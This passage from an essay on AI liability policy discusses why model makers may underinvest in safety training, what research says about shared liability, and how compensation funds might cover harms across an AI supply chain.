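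In both models, the firm that makes the general-purpose AI model may invest too little. In Tsoy's version, the firm's safety training helps every customer, but it negotiates with each one separately and recovers only part of the benefit. Together, the customers would be willing to pay for more training, just as the 100 operators would pay for the developer's fix, but separate negotiations do not produce it. Making the firm liable for accidents changes little, because it passes the cost on in higher fees. A compulsory minimum or a subsidy can increase its investment, though too strict a minimum could drive it out of the market.

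Tsoy assumes identical firms and perfect enforcement, and considers minor errors that become rarer with more training data. Prompt injection does not fit this description of errors well, because attackers look for whatever the training missed.

### What is known about sharing liability

Legislators should be cautious about relying on liability alone, given evidence from outside AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes mixed findings on product liability, including cases where more liability had little or no effect on safety. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) analyses contests where a manager may have to pay part of a contestant's fine. If the expected fine is modest, sharing it never reduces cheating and can increase it, because the contestant pays less and the manager still has too little at stake to intervene. Sharing can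 help when fines are high. A contest differs greatly from a software contract, but the equal split in the 100-operator example fails for a similar reason. It leaves the operators with too small a share of the loss to justify the control.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in doing so. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability for failures across the layers of an agent system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly does this by extending strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, but it does not settle how much an operator should pay for granting too many permissions.

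Another obstacle is that a victim would struggle to prove how much each company contributed to the harm when one supplies data, a second trains a model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), which considers this case, suggests borrowing from US rules on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. It also points to the US vaccine injury fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, without the government finding that a vaccine caused the injury.

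A similar fund could compensate the insurer's customer without proof of which of the three firms was at fault. But if every firm contributed the same amount regardless of its security, the fund would give them no reason to improve it, so the fund could supplement liability for fault but not replace it.
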